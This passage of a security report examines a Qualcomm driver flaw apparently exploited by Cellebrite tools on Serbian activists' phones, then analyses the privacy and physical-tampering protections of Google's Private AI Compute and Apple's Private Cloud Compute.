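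Conghui Wang of Amnesty's Security Lab found another way to trigger the same error. A program can load unsigned code onto Hexagon, and that code can send back false identifiers that make the driver release the wrong record. Apple's signature check should block this method on the Neural Engine.

Jenkins identified the flaw behind the crashes by elimination. Three of the six flaws could have produced similar crashes, but one would have left messages that are missing from the logs, and another affects only kernels newer than the phone's. That leaves CVE-2024-43047, unless the attacker used a seventh flaw that the search missed. Jenkins concedes that the match is not proven beyond doubt, but is confident that attackers were exploiting the driver. Qualcomm was also cautious, writing that the flaw "may be under limited, targeted exploitation", according to TechTarget's *High severity Qualcomm zero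 day vulnerability under attack*.

### Phones in Serbian police stations

The crash logs came from a Xiaomi phone belonging to Ivan Bjelić, a Serbian environmental activist. According to Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024), police stopped Bjelić on a bus on 17 December 2023, the date recorded in the log. At the station, officers gave him a written order to unlock the phone and hand over the PIN, then kept the phone for several hours.

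Someone connected the phone to another device by USB at about 17:55 and copied several programs onto it, including one named falcon. The kernel crashed about 30 seconds after falcon's first recorded call to Qualcomm's driver.

Amnesty attributes falcon to UFED, a set of tools that the Israeli company Cellebrite sells to police forces for unlocking phones and copying their data. A leaked Cellebrite manual refers to a falcon process, and other researchers had already linked two other programs on the phone to UFED. UFED's log files on the phone show that it read protected files, so the evidence that the tool worked is stronger than the evidence about which flaw it used.

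The police already had the PIN, but a computer connected to an unlocked Android phone cannot normally read the private files of apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. UFED needed higher privileges to copy those files, and it probably gained them through the flaw in the Hexagon driver.

Amnesty also examined two phones on which someone had installed NoviSpy, spyware that it links to Serbia's security agency. Neither phone had a Qualcomm chip.

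| Owner and date | Chip maker | Did the owner give the PIN? | What Amnesty found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Bjelić, activist, December 2023 | Qualcomm | Yes, under a written order | UFED gained higher privileges and read protected files |
| Slaviša Milanov, journalist, February 2024 | MediaTek | No | UFED unlocked the phone, then someone installed NoviSpy |
| Nikola Ristić, activist, November 2024 | HiSilicon | No | UFED unlocked the phone, then someone installed NoviSpy |

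The Qualcomm flaw therefore does not explain how police unlocked those two phones. Amnesty could not identify the flaw used on Milanov's phone, but suspects one in the code that starts the phone. Investigators also found an identical copy of falcon on his phone. Falcon seems to be a general loader that can run different attacks, so its presence does not mean that someone attacked an accelerator.

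Cellebrite told Amnesty that its software does not install malware and that it licenses its products only for lawful use. Amnesty found no UFED feature for installing spyware, but anyone holding an unlocked phone can install an app by hand. Security Affairs' *Serbian student activist's phone hacked using Cellebrite zero-day exploit* reports that Cellebrite said in February 2025 it had blocked Serbia from using its products. The article covers another Cellebrite attack, which Amnesty had found on a student's phone. That attack exploited flaws in Android's USB drivers, which are used by phones with many different chips.

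Police use of these tools remains controversial. Krapiva and Oribhabor (2026), in *Russia used Cellebrite tech to hack prominent activist*, describe evidence that Russian authorities used one on Andrey Pivovarov's phone after Cellebrite said it had stopped selling to Russia. Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (December 2026) reported that authorities across Europe were using Cellebrite's software on activists, journalists and migrants.

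### How long a fix takes

A fix for a chip maker's driver passes through several companies before it reaches a phone. For CVE-2024-43047, the process took months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2023 | Falcon crashes the kernel on Bjelić's phone |
| 29 July 2024 | Researchers report the flaw to Qualcomm (Amnesty gives the month as August) |
| 2 September 2024 | Qualcomm begins to notify its customers |
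| October 2024 | Qualcomm publishes the flaw and says phone makers have the fix |
| November 2024 | Google lists the flaw in Android's monthly security bulletin |

The flaw's severity score was 7.8 out of 10, which counts as "high". After November, each phone maker still had to add the fix to its own version of Android and send it to users. Qualcomm missed the usual 90-day deadline for two of the six flaws, and one of them was still unfixed after 145 days, when Jenkins published the analysis.

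Bjelić's phone was nine months behind on security fixes, the last of which were dated March 2023. A newer update would not have closed this flaw, because no fix existed yet. Old software matters more on a phone like Ristić's, which had received no security fixes since August 2020. An attacker could choose from more than four years of published flaws and would not need a secret one.

Researchers continued to find ways to attack phones through their coprocessors in 2025 and 2026. Jheng and Pan (2025), in *AI Accelerated Exploiting Compromising MTE Enabled Pixel from DSP Coprocessor*, attacked a Google Pixel through its signal processor, even though the phone's hardware feature for catching memory errors was turned on. CODE BLUE's *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor Pwning Samsung for fun and profit* (2025) still lists Samsung's NPU among the targets for attacking the company's phones. In the 2026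 talk *From Zero To Root*, Gong described reaching Qualcomm's driver from an app with no permissions and using it to take over a current phone.

An attacker can also reach a driver remotely. In January 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) described an attack on the Pixel 9 that requires no action by the user. It starts with a flaw in the software that decodes Dolby audio. Android runs that software in a sandbox, but a flawed driver was accessible from inside it.

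Google initially rated the driver flaw only "moderate". It rated a Pixel 10 flaw with the same impact "high" and fixed it in February 2026, 71 days after the report, which Google Project Zero (2026) considered notably fast. Both drivers appear to serve video hardware, not neural networks, so their flaws are only indirect evidence of how Google treats flaws in its neural accelerators. These cases do not provide a count of advisories, and none involves MediaTek's accelerator.

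### When someone else holds the phone

A driver flaw is much more practical for someone who has seized a phone than the measurements that worked on the Edge TPU and Jetson boards. Exploiting the flaw takes a cable and a few minutes, and the data is often still on the phone. Amnesty expects seizure to become a more common way to install spyware as remote attacks become harder and more expensive. Some governments have proposed letting police secretly enter homes to infect devices.

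Cellebrite also has to keep the flaws it exploits secret, because each use can leave traces like those on Bjelić's phone. It has let customers send phones that UFED could not unlock to a Cellebrite laboratory, where outsiders cannot study the attack.

Amnesty advises people at risk to turn their phone off before a protest or border crossing, because a phone that has been unlocked since it was turned on keeps encryption keys in memory. Turning the phone off is not always enough. Milanov's phone was off when police took it, and they apparently had its code within about half an hour. A long passphrase helps if the tool has to guess it.

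Phone makers can have phones block unknown USB devices while locked, restart automatically after a period without use, and require the PIN again before risky actions. This last measure seems to have worked in August 2024, when officers took an activist's unlocked phone out of an interview room and tried to install two apps. Google's malware scanner required a PIN or fingerprint, and the installation failed.

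None of this would have helped Bjelić, who had to give up the PIN. The only protection left on that phone was the separation between apps, which depended on the security of every driver that falcon could reach. Amnesty therefore urges manufacturers to audit the drivers and startup code that someone with physical access to a phone can attack.

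## Google's cloud TPUs: Private AI Compute and its security review

Google's data-center TPUs are much harder to obtain than a phone, which police can seize, or an Edge TPU, which a competitor can buy. Google does not sell them as individual chips, and for most of their history it offered them only through its cloud, so only people working in the data center had physical access to them.

TPUXtract and *Leaking at the Edge* both attacked the Edge TPU, and their methods would not transfer easily to a server. Even Google's first data-center TPU had 16 times as many multiply-and-add units as researchers believe the Edge TPU has, so each unit accounts for a smaller share of the chip's emissions. A server also handles requests from many people, often in the same pass, and a technician holding a probe over one for days would attract attention. Someone with their own TPU would face fewer of these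 obstacles.

### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Some companies can now install TPUs in their own data centers, as Vahdat (2026) confirmed in November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google executives had said in July that the TPU was starting to become a commercial hardware business, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms and universities, but that number doesn't show how many have TPUs on their own premises. Oracle also plans to offer TPUs in its cloud, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

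A company that hosts its own TPUs has much the same access as the owner of a Coral board. It can run models of its choice for weeks and take measurements, as far as its contract with Google allows. It could learn how the chip leaks information, though it has no reason to steal its own data. The risk is greater when the data or model belongs to someone else, such as when an AI lab puts its weights on a customer's hardware or a bank rents a TPU from Oracle. The technicians then work for neither Google nor the owner of the data or model.

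Private AI Compute, Google's service for sensitive requests from phones, runs on the company's in-house infrastructure, so these sales do not directly affect it.

### From the phone to the TPU and back

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 for tasks that need a larger model than a phone can run. It first used the service on Pixel phones, to improve suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and to summarize recordings in more languages. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promised that no one but the user, "not even Google", would be able to access the data.

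When someone uses Private AI Compute to summarize a recorded interview, their phone must first prove that it is a genuine device without linking the request to its owner. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how. The phone has a certificate installed by its manufacturer. A Google server, called the issuance server, checks the certificate and whether the phone has made too many requests, then signs a token that grants access to the service. The server uses a blind signature, which lets it sign the token without seeing it.

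Real keys have hundreds of digits, but small numbers show the principle. Suppose the server's public key is 7, its private key is 3, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The phone picks 14 as its token and 4 as a random number. It then disguises the token:

4⁷ × 14 = 229,376, which leaves 26

The server signs the 26 with its private key:

26³ = 17,576, which leaves 20

The phone divides 20 by its random number, 4, and gets 5, which is a valid signature for the token. Anyone can check this with the public key, because 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 14. The issuance server has seen only 26 and 20. A token of 13 with a random number of 8 would also have produced 26, so the server can't recognize the token when the phone uses it later.

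The phone shows the signed token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet companies independent of Google. The relay forwards the encrypted request to Google without the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection.

The request then arrives at a front-end server running in a TEE that uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and isolates the virtual machine from the computer's administrator. Researchers with physical access have defeated AMD's memory encryption. Another group of servers, also in TEEs, chooses a TPU machine, which runs one of Google's Gemini models. A third group checks the response against Google's policies and for copyrighted content before it returns to the phone. In the version launched in 2025, Google discards the data when the session ends.

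| System | Can it identify the phone? | Can it read the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuance server | Yes, from its certificate | No |
| Relay | It knows the IP address | No |
| Front-end, routing and safety servers | No | Yes, inside an AMD-based TEE |
| TPU machine | No | Yes, inside Google's hardened platform |

A request can still identify its sender, for example if it contains a name. Google and the relay company could also combine their records to link a request to a user. Anderson and colleagues think this would most likely happen through a court order, since the relay company's contract with Google forbids it.

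### How the phone decides to trust a server

The phone's software contains a public key, and only a system that can use the matching private key can read the request. Google stores the private key in Keystore, a service that decrypts data for a front-end server only if the server has an authorization token. Borg Prime, which manages all the tasks on Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

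The phone therefore relies on Google's internal systems to check the server properly. The servers also use tokens from Borg Prime to authenticate each other. Someone who controlled Borg Prime could authorize a front-end server modified to copy every request, and phones would accept that server.

### The hardened TPU platform

AMD's technology protects virtual machines on ordinary processors, so Google had to secure the TPU machines in another way. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief Google published at the launch, calls the solution a "hardened TPU platform" and also a Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation. Google describes the protection as "comparable to a typical TEE".

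The root of trust is Titan, Google's security chip. Google installs keys tied to Titan at the factory. When a machine starts, it uses these keys to prove which software it has loaded, from the first code that can be changed up to the operating system. An internal Google service checks that software against a list of approved versions. If the software matches, the machine receives a secret key that other servers and phones require before communicating with it. An attacker who copied the factory keys might pass off another machine as genuine.

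Administrators usually manage servers through a shell, a program that runs the commands they type. Google says nobody can open a shell on a machine in Private AI Compute, even in an emergency. This removes the easiest way for an insider to read data from a running TPU machine. Google relies on data-center security, memory encryption and an IOMMU to protect against an insider with a hardware probe, who wouldn't need a shell.

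The brief is sometimes unclear about which machines have which protection. One sentence attributes an AMD-based TEE to "CPU and TPU workloads", but the next describes the separate TPU platform, and the diagram shows AMD's technology only on the other servers.

| Protection | Servers with AMD processors | TPU machines |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | AMD's SEV-SNP | Google's hardened platform |
| Root of trust shown in the diagram | AMD's hardware | Titan |
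| No shell access | Yes | Yes, stated specifically |
| Memory encryption | Yes, stated specifically | Only in a general statement about the whole system |
| IOMMU | Only in the general statement | Only in the general statement |

It is therefore unclear whether a TPU encrypts its own memory. This may not matter much, because Wang and colleagues rated the physical threat to high-bandwidth memory as minimal. The connection between the host processor and the TPU inside each server may be a bigger concern. Google's brief describes encryption between servers but does not mention any on this connection. The Hermes attack captured models on the same kind of connection, between a host processor and a GPU.

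Google addressed that connection in the TPU 8tx, a system for governments and regulated companies that it announced in November 2026. The 8tx combines an existing TPU with an AMD host processor. TechRadar, citing AMD, reports that the host checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, and hardware isolation protects them while the TPU uses them.

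According to *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), AMD and Google call the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with "hardware-enforced confidential computing". They may think the older hardened platform falls short of that description, or they may exclude it only because cloud customers could not rent it. In November, Google's documentation still said that customers could not attach a TPU to one of its confidential virtual machines.

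Select customers will also be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the 8tx makes it harder for the people operating a site to reach sensitive data. Outsiders can't assess this claim yet, because Google has not published important security details and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the system as "coming soon".

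### A hundred days of review

Google hired NCC Group, the consultancy that had compared on-device and cloud AI for it in 2024, to review Private AI Compute before the launch. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), ten consultants carried out the reviews remotely between April and September 2025. The work took 100 person-days.

The consultants spent 21 days on the architecture of the whole system, 64 on detailed reviews of selected software and 15 on the public report. The architecture review included the hardened TPU platform, but none of the detailed reviews examined the TPU hardware. Google excluded AMD's platform and the phone apps from the scope. The review is therefore good evidence about how the software fits together, but provides little evidence about how the chips would withstand a physical attack.

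Anderson and colleagues reported 11 findings. They rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational, with none high or critical.

| Finding | Risk | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Timing can link a user to a request | Medium | The many users on the system make this difficult |
| Two ways to exhaust a program's memory with messages or attestation data | Medium | Working on fixes |
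| The session protocol does not verify a complete record of its own messages | Low | Designing a fix |
| A malicious app can use up a phone's quota of certificates | Low | Investigating |
| A crash tool shows the programs' error output | Informational | Software removes user data from it |

The memory and quota problems could interrupt the service but do not expose data. The timing problem could reveal which phone sent a request, which the relay is meant to hide. If only one phone requests a token just before a request arrives, the request probably came from that phone. A single insider might be able to compare these times, and Anderson and colleagues consider this the most prominent privacy risk in the system.

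Google's reply is stronger for a single request than for a recognizable series of them. Suppose a million phones use the service, and each has a 1 percent chance of requesting a token in the right few seconds. About 10,000 phones would match any one request by chance. But if someone uploads an unusually large document every evening, an insider could recognize the requests as coming from the same person. About 100 phones would match on two evenings by chance, and only about one would match on three. Anderson and colleagues expected Google to add a further defense.

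The size of an encrypted message also reveals information about the length of its text, because the system does not add padding. Length alone rarely gives away the content, but it could help an observer who already has a good guess.

The consultants had to take some of Google's claims on trust. They lacked permission to inspect the crash system, so Google crashed three programs during a shared-screen session to show that none saved its memory to a file. The consultants had only a brief look at more than 370 connections to other Google services, with little background information. They found the rules on administrator access reasonable but didn't test how Google had implemented them. Those rules include a repair mode with broader permissions. Google says this mode requires a fresh installation and can't reach user data.

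### Why the hardware maker must be trusted

Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to user data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to" expose it. This is a weaker promise than "not even Google". They argue that no practical system could avoid the exception:

1. Inference has to take place on some physical machine.
2. If the machine computes on readable data, the data is available to its circuits.
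3. Whoever designs and builds the machine can add a hidden way to get the data out.
4. There is no practical way to run a large model on data that the machine cannot read.
5. Google designs and builds the TPU platform.

Users therefore have to trust Google, whatever the software does. Google can at most protect them from rogue employees, and Anderson and colleagues think the system does this well. They write that Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware each have their own procedures to stop a single insider from compromising them.

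The fourth premise depends on two cryptographic methods being too slow. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the user can read. Blind signatures similarly let a server perform one simple operation, signing a number without knowing what it stands for. A language model needs a vast number of multiplications and other operations, and Anderson and colleagues say the best known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for this.

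Multi-party computation divides the work among several companies. As with masking, each receives a random-looking share of the data, which reveals nothing without the other shares. But the companies would have to exchange messages for steps such as activation functions, which they cannot compute by working on their shares separately.

Both methods can already handle small jobs such as creating a digital signature. Anderson and colleagues estimate that AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. If a signature took a hundredth of a second, a job a million times larger would take almost three hours at the same speed, and one a billion times larger would take nearly four months. Using more computers would shorten this but cost too much for a phone assistant. The premise is sound for now, but faster methods could make it outdated.

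The third premise is also hard to dispute, but a hidden circuit is not enough to steal data, because the data still has to leave the building. A chip maker that sells to an independent operator would need to get the data out through that operator's network, where someone might notice. This obstacle is much smaller for Google, which also runs the network.

The argument's main weakness is that it justifies trust in the chip's maker, while Private AI Compute also requires trust in Google as the operator that approves the software. Altering a chip takes a long time and involves many people, and the change remains in the hardware, where it can be examined later. Authorizing a modified server through Borg Prime could be much quicker, and Google could reverse it afterward. Anderson and colleagues use Borg Prime, not a secret circuit, as their example of how Google could expose data.

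A company can separate these roles to some extent. Apple's comparable system now also runs on Google's cloud, but Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, according to the company's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Google could also let outsiders check its approvals. Neither measure would rule out a hidden circuit, but both would make it harder to misuse the software unnoticed.

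Pixel owners already have to trust Google to some extent, because it designs the phone and its operating system. Researchers can buy a Pixel, open it and monitor the data it sends, but they can't do that with a TPU in Google's data center. Moving a task from the phone to the data center therefore makes it harder to check whether that trust is justified.

### What outsiders could check

At launch, outsiders could read the public summary of NCC Group's review and the source code for the encrypted sessions between phone and server. Pixel owners could see in their phone's network log when the phone had used the service. Google also published a digest of each server program, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one byte of the program almost certainly changes the digest.

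A digest is useful only to someone who has a file to compare it with, and Google had not made the server programs public. Outsiders also could not inspect the attestations that would show which programs were running. Anderson and colleagues wrote that, in effect, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could tell whether someone had compromised a component.

Even an auditor with access could have missed a program approved with an attacker's key, because Google's instructions did not explain how to confirm that the approval keys were the right ones. The checking tool also repeated whatever text it received, so the consultants could make it display a false confirmation. Google says it has fixed the tool. The consultants were also unsure whether the log covered all the configuration files, which can change what an approved program does.

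Google promised to let experts inspect attestations, make more code available and pay researchers who found flaws. In September 2026 it published an updated technical brief, audit results and a tamper-proof public record of its server software, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. Phones will be able to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before sending personal data.

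If phones refuse any program missing from the public record, Google can no longer run a secretly modified server without publishing evidence of it. Researchers would still have to find the entry and work out what the program does, which is much easier with the source code than with a digest. The record covers only software, so the argument about hidden circuits still applies.

At the same time, Google announced in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) that it plans to store information about each user so that an assistant can continue a task on another device. Until then, Private AI Compute had kept nothing after a task, so an attacker who broke into a server could not read old requests. The stored data will be encrypted, with the keys kept only on the user's devices. A server will decrypt it briefly in isolated memory when the model needs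 it.

A stolen storage drive should therefore be useless without the user's phone. But the phone becomes a more valuable target, because someone who takes control of it, as falcon did with Ivan Bjelić's, might also be able to access what the assistant has stored in the cloud.

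## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: guarding servers against physical tampering

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, a year before Google's Private AI Compute, to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In both services, the device sends an encrypted request through an outside relay to a server, which must decrypt it to run the model. Apple gave more weight than Google to people who might tamper with that server. The threat model in Apple's launch announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, includes an attacker with physical access who can defeat some of the hardware's protections and perhaps read data as the server processes it.

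Processor makers commonly don't promise that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) will stop attackers with physical access. Apple wanted its data centers to have the same security as its phones, which have to stay secure even when stolen. It also promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Apple", and that promise has to cover Apple's own technicians.

Ordinary phone use can send private text to these servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analyzed the software on Apple's devices and found that summarizing an email or suggesting a reply uses the cloud, while proofreading and image generation stay on the device. The system chooses between the two without notifying the user, and no setting restricts it to local models.

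### Making one server nearly useless

Apple accepts that a skilled attacker may break into a single server. It therefore aims for "non-targetability", which means an attacker should not be able to go after one person's data without attacking the whole system. In particular, someone who controls one server must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it.

As in Google's service, the relay and a blind signature hide whose phone sent a request, including from the load balancer, which distributes requests. The load balancer gives the phone a list of servers that are likely to be free, and the phone encrypts its request for those servers only.

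If an attacker controls k of N servers, and every server is equally likely to handle a request, the attacker will see about k/N of all requests. With 10 servers out of 10,000, the attacker will see about one request in 1,000, and a particular journalist's requests are no more likely to be among them than anyone else's.

To see more user data, the attacker has to tamper with more servers, which increases the risk of discovery. If the attacker alters k servers and Apple has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing each one, the chance that Apple notices at least one is 1 − 0.99^k.

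| Servers altered, out of 10,000 | Share of requests exposed | Chance that Apple notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | More than 99.9% |

In the last column, each alteration has an independent chance of being detected. That is reasonable if a technician opens servers one at a time, but too optimistic if an attacker alters a component at the factory, because an inspection that misses the change once will probably miss it every time.

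A patient attacker's small share of requests also adds up over time. Someone who makes 20 requests a day makes 7,300 a year, and an attacker with 10 of the 10,000 servers would see about seven of them. The attacker would not know who sent them unless the text identified the sender, but could search everything the servers received for a particular name.

Dittmar and colleagues found that a server can also tell which requests belong together. Each device holds a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of one-time tokens. It sends the long-lived token along inside the encrypted request. Each one-time token contains a number that the device calculates as

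SHA-256(long-lived token, salt)

where the salt is a random value and SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating a digest. A server with both tokens and the salt can confirm that they match, and can recognize later requests from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request, but that is exactly the server a physical attacker would control. If the phone kept the same long-lived token all year, the seven requests in the example would form a single file, and a name in one of them would identify the rest.

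The researchers reported this to Apple before publishing. Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol unchanged, according to Dittmar and colleagues.

Other routing details can raise the attacker's share above k/N. Apple can spread one request over several servers. If three servers handle each request, the chance that at least one is among the attacker's ten rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.3 percent. The phone also encrypts each request for every server on its list. If the list has 50 servers, at least one of the attacker's ten could decrypt about 5 percent of requests, but the attacker would need a way to copy requests on their way to other servers.

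An attacker who also took over the load balancer could put the ten altered servers on every list. Apple says outsiders could detect this statistically. With lists of 50, each server should appear on about 5 lists in every 1,000, so a server that appeared on all 1,000 would stand out. The attacker could not do this for only one person's requests, because the load balancer cannot identify them.

### From the factory to the first request

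Non-targetability only helps if most servers are intact, so Apple checks each one before use. At the factory, it inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. This should reveal an extra chip on a circuit board or a swapped part. It is less likely to reveal a change inside a chip, especially one the manufacturer made before Apple had an unaltered chip for comparison.

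Apple then seals the server and activates a tamper switch, which is meant to detect someone opening the case. This makes it harder to attach a probe or rewire the board during shipping or in the data center. How much the switch protects depends on what it triggers. Erasing the keys would protect the data, while recording the event would only give a warning. The seal also doesn't prevent measurements from outside the case, such as of the power supply or faint radio emissions, although these would be hard to interpret on a busy server.

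Repairs give an attacker another opportunity to tamper with servers. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (August 2026) described leaked photos of a case with room for a dozen or more boards, each with its own M5 chip and designed for quick replacement. Nobody has verified the photos, which may show a prototype. If they are accurate and each board counts as a server in Apple's sense, opening one case could give an attacker access to a dozen or more servers.

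When a server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again, using records from independent sources, to guard against someone replacing or altering it in transit. They compare the server with its recorded state when it left the factory, so they would miss any tampering that happened before the factory made that record. The check also cannot detect tampering by a technician a month later.

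An observer from outside Apple monitors this process, making it harder for employees to skip a check or conspire to approve a bad server. But Apple designed the procedure, and the observer can't see inside a chip any better than the employees can.

A server that passes inspection gets a certificate for keys tied to its Secure Enclave. Those keys derive from a unique number built into the chip, and Apple says nobody can copy or extract them. Phones send data only to servers with a valid certificate, which prevents an impostor machine from receiving it. The Secure Enclave also creates new encryption keys for the server's storage at every restart, so the data on a stolen drive is unreadable.

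The Secure Enclave is the root of trust, but a permanent flaw in a chip's startup code, like the one that checkm8 exploits in older iPhones, could let an attacker run altered software on a server with a genuine certificate. The Secure Enclave also can't keep data encrypted while the chip computes on it. However, that data is harder to intercept on Apple's chips than on most servers, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and there is no socket where an attacker could insert an interposer.

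Apple publishes, in a log that it can add to but not secretly change, a digest of all the software its servers run. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. This prevents Apple, or someone who has stolen its signing keys, from secretly running a version that copies requests. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so a bad version could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it.

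Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's servers did not always behave as the published source code and documentation describe. The source code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but the servers accepted tokens whose signature the researchers had replaced with zeros. The servers also did not check that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, contrary to Apple's documentation, and they accepted some one-time tokens two to five times. None of this exposes anyone's data, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. But researchers cannot rely on reading the source code alone, and they cannot compile it themselves and compare the result with Apple's program, because Apple's builds are not reproducible.

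Apple gives researchers unusually good tools for studying the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a slightly modified virtual version of a server, including its Secure Enclave, that runs on a Mac. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code on the servers, and its reward program includes attacks that use physical or internal access. But a virtual server has no seal or tamper switch to test, so outsiders have to rely on Apple and its auditor for those.

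### What the auditor examined

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the process that prepares Apple's servers for use. It published its opinion on June 25, 2026, in a SOC 3 report, the short public form of a standard audit of a company's controls. The firm concluded that Apple's controls were effective throughout the period from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026. Ernst & Young's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025) covers the year to July 31, 2025, so there is no gap between the two audit periods.

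The process ends in what Apple calls a ceremony, which can certify thousands of servers at a time and requires members of three separate Apple teams. They first confirm that the software running the ceremony is an approved version. That software runs five checks on each server and denies a certificate to any server that fails one. Its sources include the public log, where it looks up the software each server is running. An offline certificate authority signs the certificates, and the software also confirms that the signing hardware has not issued any outside a ceremony.

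This is useful evidence that Apple follows its procedure. A single corrupt employee would have trouble getting a false certificate, because the other two teams would have to cooperate or fail to notice.

The audit gives much less assurance about what happens after a server starts work. Apple uses its own data centers and space in buildings run by other companies. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC provide physical security at such sites, and Ernst & Young did not examine whether their controls existed or worked. Apple reviews those companies' audit reports once a year.

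The guards, cameras and door locks that should stop a technician from reaching a server are therefore outside the audit at these sites. Apple expects the three companies to approve each person's access, review the permissions every quarter and cancel them within 24 hours of deactivating someone's employee or vendor record. It also expects them to keep camera images for 90 days, so if Apple discovered tampering six months after it happened, the recording might no longer exist.

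Ernst & Young also did not assess Apple's AI services or its wider management of cybersecurity risk. It lists persistent attackers with advanced technical means among the limitations of any such audit, and that description fits the attacker in Apple's threat model.

### Nvidia GPUs in Google's buildings

The audit describes servers built around Apple's own chips. The audit period ended a few weeks before Apple announced in June 2026 that some requests would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple's own servers remain in service. According to Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, the new Siri uses a 1.2-trillion-parameter model based on Google's Gemini technology.

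The hardware has changed, but Apple says its five requirements for it "remain exactly the same". Besides non-targetability, Apple requires that servers keep no personal data after answering, that technical measures enforce the guarantees, that administrators have no special access, and that outsiders can verify all this.

| Purpose | Apple's own servers | Servers in Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
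| Establish that the hardware is genuine | Images, seal, tamper switch, revalidation, certificate | A ledger of all hardware in the service, which nobody can secretly edit |
| Support the attestation | Secure Enclave | At least two roots of trust from independent vendors, for components that could leak user data |
| Protect data during processing | Apple's chip and a reduced operating system | Intel's TDX for the processor, Nvidia's confidential computing for the GPU |
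| Decide which software phones trust | Apple's signature and the public log | Apple's approval, with all programs published |

TDX is Intel's equivalent of the AMD technology in Google's Private AI Compute. The servers also contain Google's Titan chip.

The ledger makes it harder to add an unknown server to the service, because the server's identity would be missing from the list. It does not show that a listed server is still in its original condition, since the server's entry would stay the same if a technician added an interposer. Apple's June announcement does not mention factory images, seals or tamper switches for Google's hardware, though Google may use comparable measures.

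With two roots of trust, an attacker has to forge two signatures. A rogue technician might extract a key from an Intel processor and still be unable to produce a valid statement from Titan. The benefit is smaller if the attacker is Google as a whole, because Google designs Titan and, although Intel and Nvidia are independent vendors, has physical access to their chips in a building it controls.

### Whether the guarantees carry over

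The argument that Apple's protections also hold on Google's servers is strongest for software and routing. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, so Google cannot simply install a version that records requests. If Apple routes requests to Google's servers as it does to its own, the k/N calculation still applies, because it doesn't depend on who made the chip.

Apple has also gone further than ordinary confidential computing. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, that technology aims to ensure that users need to trust only the software in the isolated area and the hardware underneath. The host software outside that area usually goes unverified, although someone who controls it may be able to mount side-channel attacks. Apple requires proof of the host software's identity too, and bars administrators from special access to it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in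 *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, say that Apple and Google developed this host software together as open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

Within each server, a separate process reads incoming network data first, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the keys. A flaw in the code that handles requests should therefore not expose the keys directly.

The new arrangement is arguably better in one respect, because some ways of cheating would require two companies to cooperate. Apple alone designs the chip, writes the operating system and approves the software for its own servers, whereas different companies do these jobs in Google's cloud.

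The physical guarantees are harder to defend. Server processors such as Intel's usually take removable memory modules, which leave room for an interposer, and researchers have used one to forge attestations for both Intel's and Nvidia's hardware. Apple treats confidential computing on its own as insufficient. At a conference in June, its security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for cloud AI whose top level includes defenses against side channels and supply-chain tampering, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). But the ledger and the second root of trust mainly address false or substituted hardware, and it is not clear what would detect a circuit added to a genuine server.

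The share of requests that one compromised server exposes also depends on the number of servers. A GPU server can handle many more requests at once than a server with one Apple chip, so Apple may need far fewer of them. If 500 machines in Google's cloud did the work of 10,000 smaller ones, one compromised machine would expose 0.2 percent of the requests instead of 0.01 percent. Apple has not published either number. Requests for the largest model can go only to servers that can run it, so for those requests N is the number of those servers, not the number in the whole service.

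Apple said the service in Google's cloud would start without all the guarantees, "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. A developer on Apple's forum asked in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors* whether the original guarantees hold on every vendor's hardware, and how users could find out where their request had gone. Someone who trusts only Apple's servers would want to know when a request goes elsewhere.

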